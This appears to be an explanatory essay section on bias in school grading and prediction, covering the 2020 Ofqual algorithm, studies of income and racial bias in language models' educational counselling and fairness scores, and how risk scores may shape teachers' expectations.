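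When students received their A-level results on August 13, about 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the algorithm and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 38 percent, from about 25 percent the year before.

The algorithm could have corrected teachers' overall generosity, but not a racial bias in their rankings. If a Black student deserved to be ranked fifth but the teacher ranked them tenth, the algorithm would have preserved the mistake in any class large enough for it to rely on ranks. This is the same problem as training a model on biased labels, except that the bias was in the input and the algorithm had no exam results to correct it with.

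Ofqual later checked for bias in both the calculated grades and the final ones, which were mostly the teachers'. It compared the gaps between ethnic groups in 2020 with those in earlier years, after adjusting for students' previous results and other characteristics. It found no evidence that either set of grades was systematically biased against ethnic minority or disadvantaged students.

This is reassuring, but the check compared teachers' judgements with the pattern in ordinary exam years. If exams were unfair to a group, teachers who were equally unfair to it would have passed. An average across subjects can also hide biases that cancel out, such as the opposite gaps in English and math that Burn, Fumagalli and Rabe found.

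The calculated grades probably didn't change how students' existing teachers treated them, because the courses were already over. They could have influenced the next teacher or a university, but the algorithm's results were withdrawn too quickly for anyone to study this.

### Language models as school counsellors

A school could also ask a language model for advice on a student. The 2026 study *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* tested this with 900 short descriptions of imaginary students. Each description appeared once with each of 14 labels, such as "African American female" or "low-income", and once with just "a student". Six models answered multiple-choice questions about each version, such as whether the student should aim for a good university or go straight to work. The answers were scored from 1 to 4.

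Income affected the models' ratings more than race did. When the models were given only a label for a student, they rated a low-income student's prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student", and an affluent student's 0.39 points higher. The 0.98-point gap between low-income and affluent students is very large on a four-point scale.

More information usually made the label matter less. The table shows the average size of the difference from "a student", regardless of direction.

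| Type of label | Label only | With average grades and attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Income or class | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Race and gender | 0.15 | 0.06 |

These averages ignore the sign of each difference, so chance alone would make them greater than zero, and the small figures on the right may partly be noise. But the fall is large, especially for income, and it resembles statistical discrimination by teachers.

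The racial differences only partly matched those found among teachers. Given only the label, the models' college advice was 0.37 points more ambitious for Black girls than for "a student". They rated Hispanic boys 0.28 points lower for gifted programmes. Asian students did well in most situations, which fits the stereotype that Shi and Zhu studied in North Carolina.

Comparing each group with "a student" can be misleading, however. One model, DeepSeek Reasoner, rated every racial group, including White students, higher than "a student". So a positive figure for Black students doesn't show that a model favours them over White students. Showing that requires comparing the two groups directly.

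The six models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant average bias for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between its ratings of rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings were still 0.29 points higher for labelled students than for "a student" when the description included average grades, so more information doesn't remove the bias from every model. A school would have to test the model it planned to use, and retest it after an update.

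The labels were also unusually explicit. A developer may have trained a model to respond carefully when a prompt says "African American", but it might respond differently to a name, a neighbourhood or the way a student writes. A subtler signal, like the brother's name in Quinn's experiment, would be a better test.

### Fairness tests and AI marking

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, compared the fairness of eight language models in nine areas, including medicine, law and education. The education test looked at whether models personalised educational content differently for different kinds of student. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less bias:

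| Model | Education score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.67 |
| Claude 4 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.20 |

Mekky and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are fairer in medicine but less fair in education. But o4-mini was the only reasoning model they tested, so its low score may have had another cause. Among the three LLaMA models, fairness did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

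A model can score high on fairness and still give bad advice, since giving every student the same useless explanation would treat them all equally. LLaMA 3B had the best education score but ranked near the bottom overall. The published scores also combine different kinds of bias, so they don't show how any model treated Black students in particular.

Neither study had models mark students' work. The identical-work design would suit testing models even better than testing teachers, because a teacher will remember an essay they have already marked, while a model can mark it under hundreds of names in separate conversations. Researchers could therefore measure how much the name changes the mark for each essay, not just the average effect across many markers.

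Even if a model marks essays fairly, a teacher might use its marks in a biased way, which an audit of the model alone would not detect. For example, the teacher may suspect cheating if the model gives a Black student a surprisingly high mark, but accept a low mark without reading the essay.

### Can a risk score lower a teacher's expectations?

*From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) warns that a low prediction can become a self-fulfilling prophecy if it leads a school to give the student less support. Accuracy checks can't reveal this, because the prediction will look accurate. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens, and no published experiment seems to have measured how a model's risk score changes teachers' expectations of Black and White students.

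The closest evidence on how risk scores might influence teachers comes from studies that gave them other information about students. Educators in Reibel's study marked an essay lower after reading an unfavourable description of the student's earlier work, and the false test results in the Pygmalion experiments had more influence on teachers who barely knew their pupils. A risk score might therefore influence teachers most at the start of ninth grade, when Wisconsin's counsellors used their scores and teachers had just met the students. But teachers may trust an algorithm more or less than a colleague's description or an IQ test.

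The Wisconsin results combine any benefit from extra help with any harm from lower expectations, so they can't show whether there was any harm. Suppose a "high risk" label made a teacher 20 points less confident that a student would graduate. If teachers' expectations matter as much for high school as Papageorge and colleagues estimate they do for college, the label would lower the student's chance of graduating by 0.14 × 20, or 2.8 points. Tutoring that raised the chance by 7.6 points would then produce the observed gain of 4.8 points. The margin of error is so wide that the data are also consistent with no harm.

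Even an accurate forecast could lower expectations, because teachers in the 2002 survey were on average too optimistic about both Black and White students. If optimism helps students, as Papageorge and colleagues argue, correcting it could harm them unless the school also used the forecast to provide help.

Georgia State University tried to make sure its warnings led to help. According to Dutta, its system tracks more than 40,000 students against about 800 risk factors. The university hired more advisers so they could contact students within about 48 hours of an alert, and gave small grants to students who were close to graduating but owed money. It reports that graduation rates rose and racial gaps narrowed sharply. Because it made these changes together, we can't tell how much the predictions contributed, or whether advisers came to expect less of the students they helped.

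A district could fairly easily measure how risk scores affect teachers' expectations. It could ask teachers to estimate each student's chance of graduating, show them the risk scores for a random half of the students, and then ask again. Comparing Black and White students with the same score and the same first estimate would show whether a poor score lowered teachers' estimates more for one group. Finding out whether the change in expectations affected graduation would take several more years and many more students. In the meantime, a school could give the scores only to the staff who arrange help, not to the teachers who grade students and recommend them for advanced courses.
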